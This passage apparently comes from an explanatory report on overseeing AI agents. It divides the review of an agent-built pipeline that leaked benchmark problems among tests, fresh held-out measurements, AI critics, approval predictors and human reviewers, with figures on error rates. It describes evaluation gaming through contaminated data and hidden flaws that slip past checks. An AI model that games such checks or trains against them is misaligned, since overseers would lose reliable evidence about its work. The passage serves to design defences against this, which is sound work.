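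Developers can instead measure early signs, such as how a model behaves in a simulated emergency. Someone then has to decide whether good behaviour in the simulation is evidence of good behaviour in a real emergency. The measurement does not settle this, and that judgement is a fuzzy task that is hard to supervise.

Other questions may have no measurable answer even in principle. A company deciding which risks to study, or how much inconvenience to accept for a little more safety, must weigh things that people value differently. Measured results can inform the choice, and an approval model could predict what a particular group would choose. When the choice also depends on technical arguments that the group struggles to follow, its members need help with those arguments before their verdicts are worth predicting.

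### Dividing the work on the leaking pipeline

A developer can therefore give each part of a review to the method that handles it best. For the leaking pipeline, the division might look like this:

| Question | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the code run and delete exact copies? | Automated tests, or a proof if the step is important enough |
| Does the gain hold up on new problems? | A measurement that the agent cannot influence |
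| Are the new problems really new, and do they test the right ability? | Reviewers with help from an AI critic |
| Can other people maintain the code? | An approval predictor, with people judging the uncertain cases |
| Does the method deserve another year of funding? | Assisted reviewers who have seen the measured results |

The main safeguard is the measurement on new problems, which works without anyone suspecting a leak, finding the reworded problems or reading the code. Suppose the developer commissions 600 problems after the agent has finished and runs both the original model and the trained one on them. Chance alone would usually move the difference between the two scores by about 3 percentage points. If the developer accepts the pipeline only when the gain is at least 6 points, a pipeline with no real gain passes less than 2% of the time, and one with a real 12-point gain fails about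 as rarely.

Assisted review protects the measurement. If the people who write the new problems borrow from the public collections that the old ones came from, the leak could return. A critic with access to the pipeline's datasets can search them for problems that resemble the new ones and show a reviewer the closest matches. When a gain disappears, the critic can also look for the cause, so that the agent does not repeat the mistake in its next pipeline.

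The approval predictor sorts only artifacts that have already passed the other checks. In the earlier set of 1,000 artifacts, a perfect predictor with a strict threshold passed 900, including all 50 with a hidden flaw. If measurements had first removed 40 of those 50 without rejecting any sound work, 860 would have passed, and the share of passed artifacts with a hidden flaw would have fallen from 5.6% to 1.2%. Neither the measurements nor the reviewers could have detected the flaws in the remaining ten, so a random sample of passed artifacts should still go to slow, assisted review.

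The developer should also record the measured result beside each verdict. Once the developer has tested enough pipelines, a model trained on those results could predict that gains will probably vanish when a pipeline deletes only exact copies. The agents should not see the new problems or train against the model's predictions. The developer will also need to replace the problems regularly, because they will increasingly influence which pipelines are kept.
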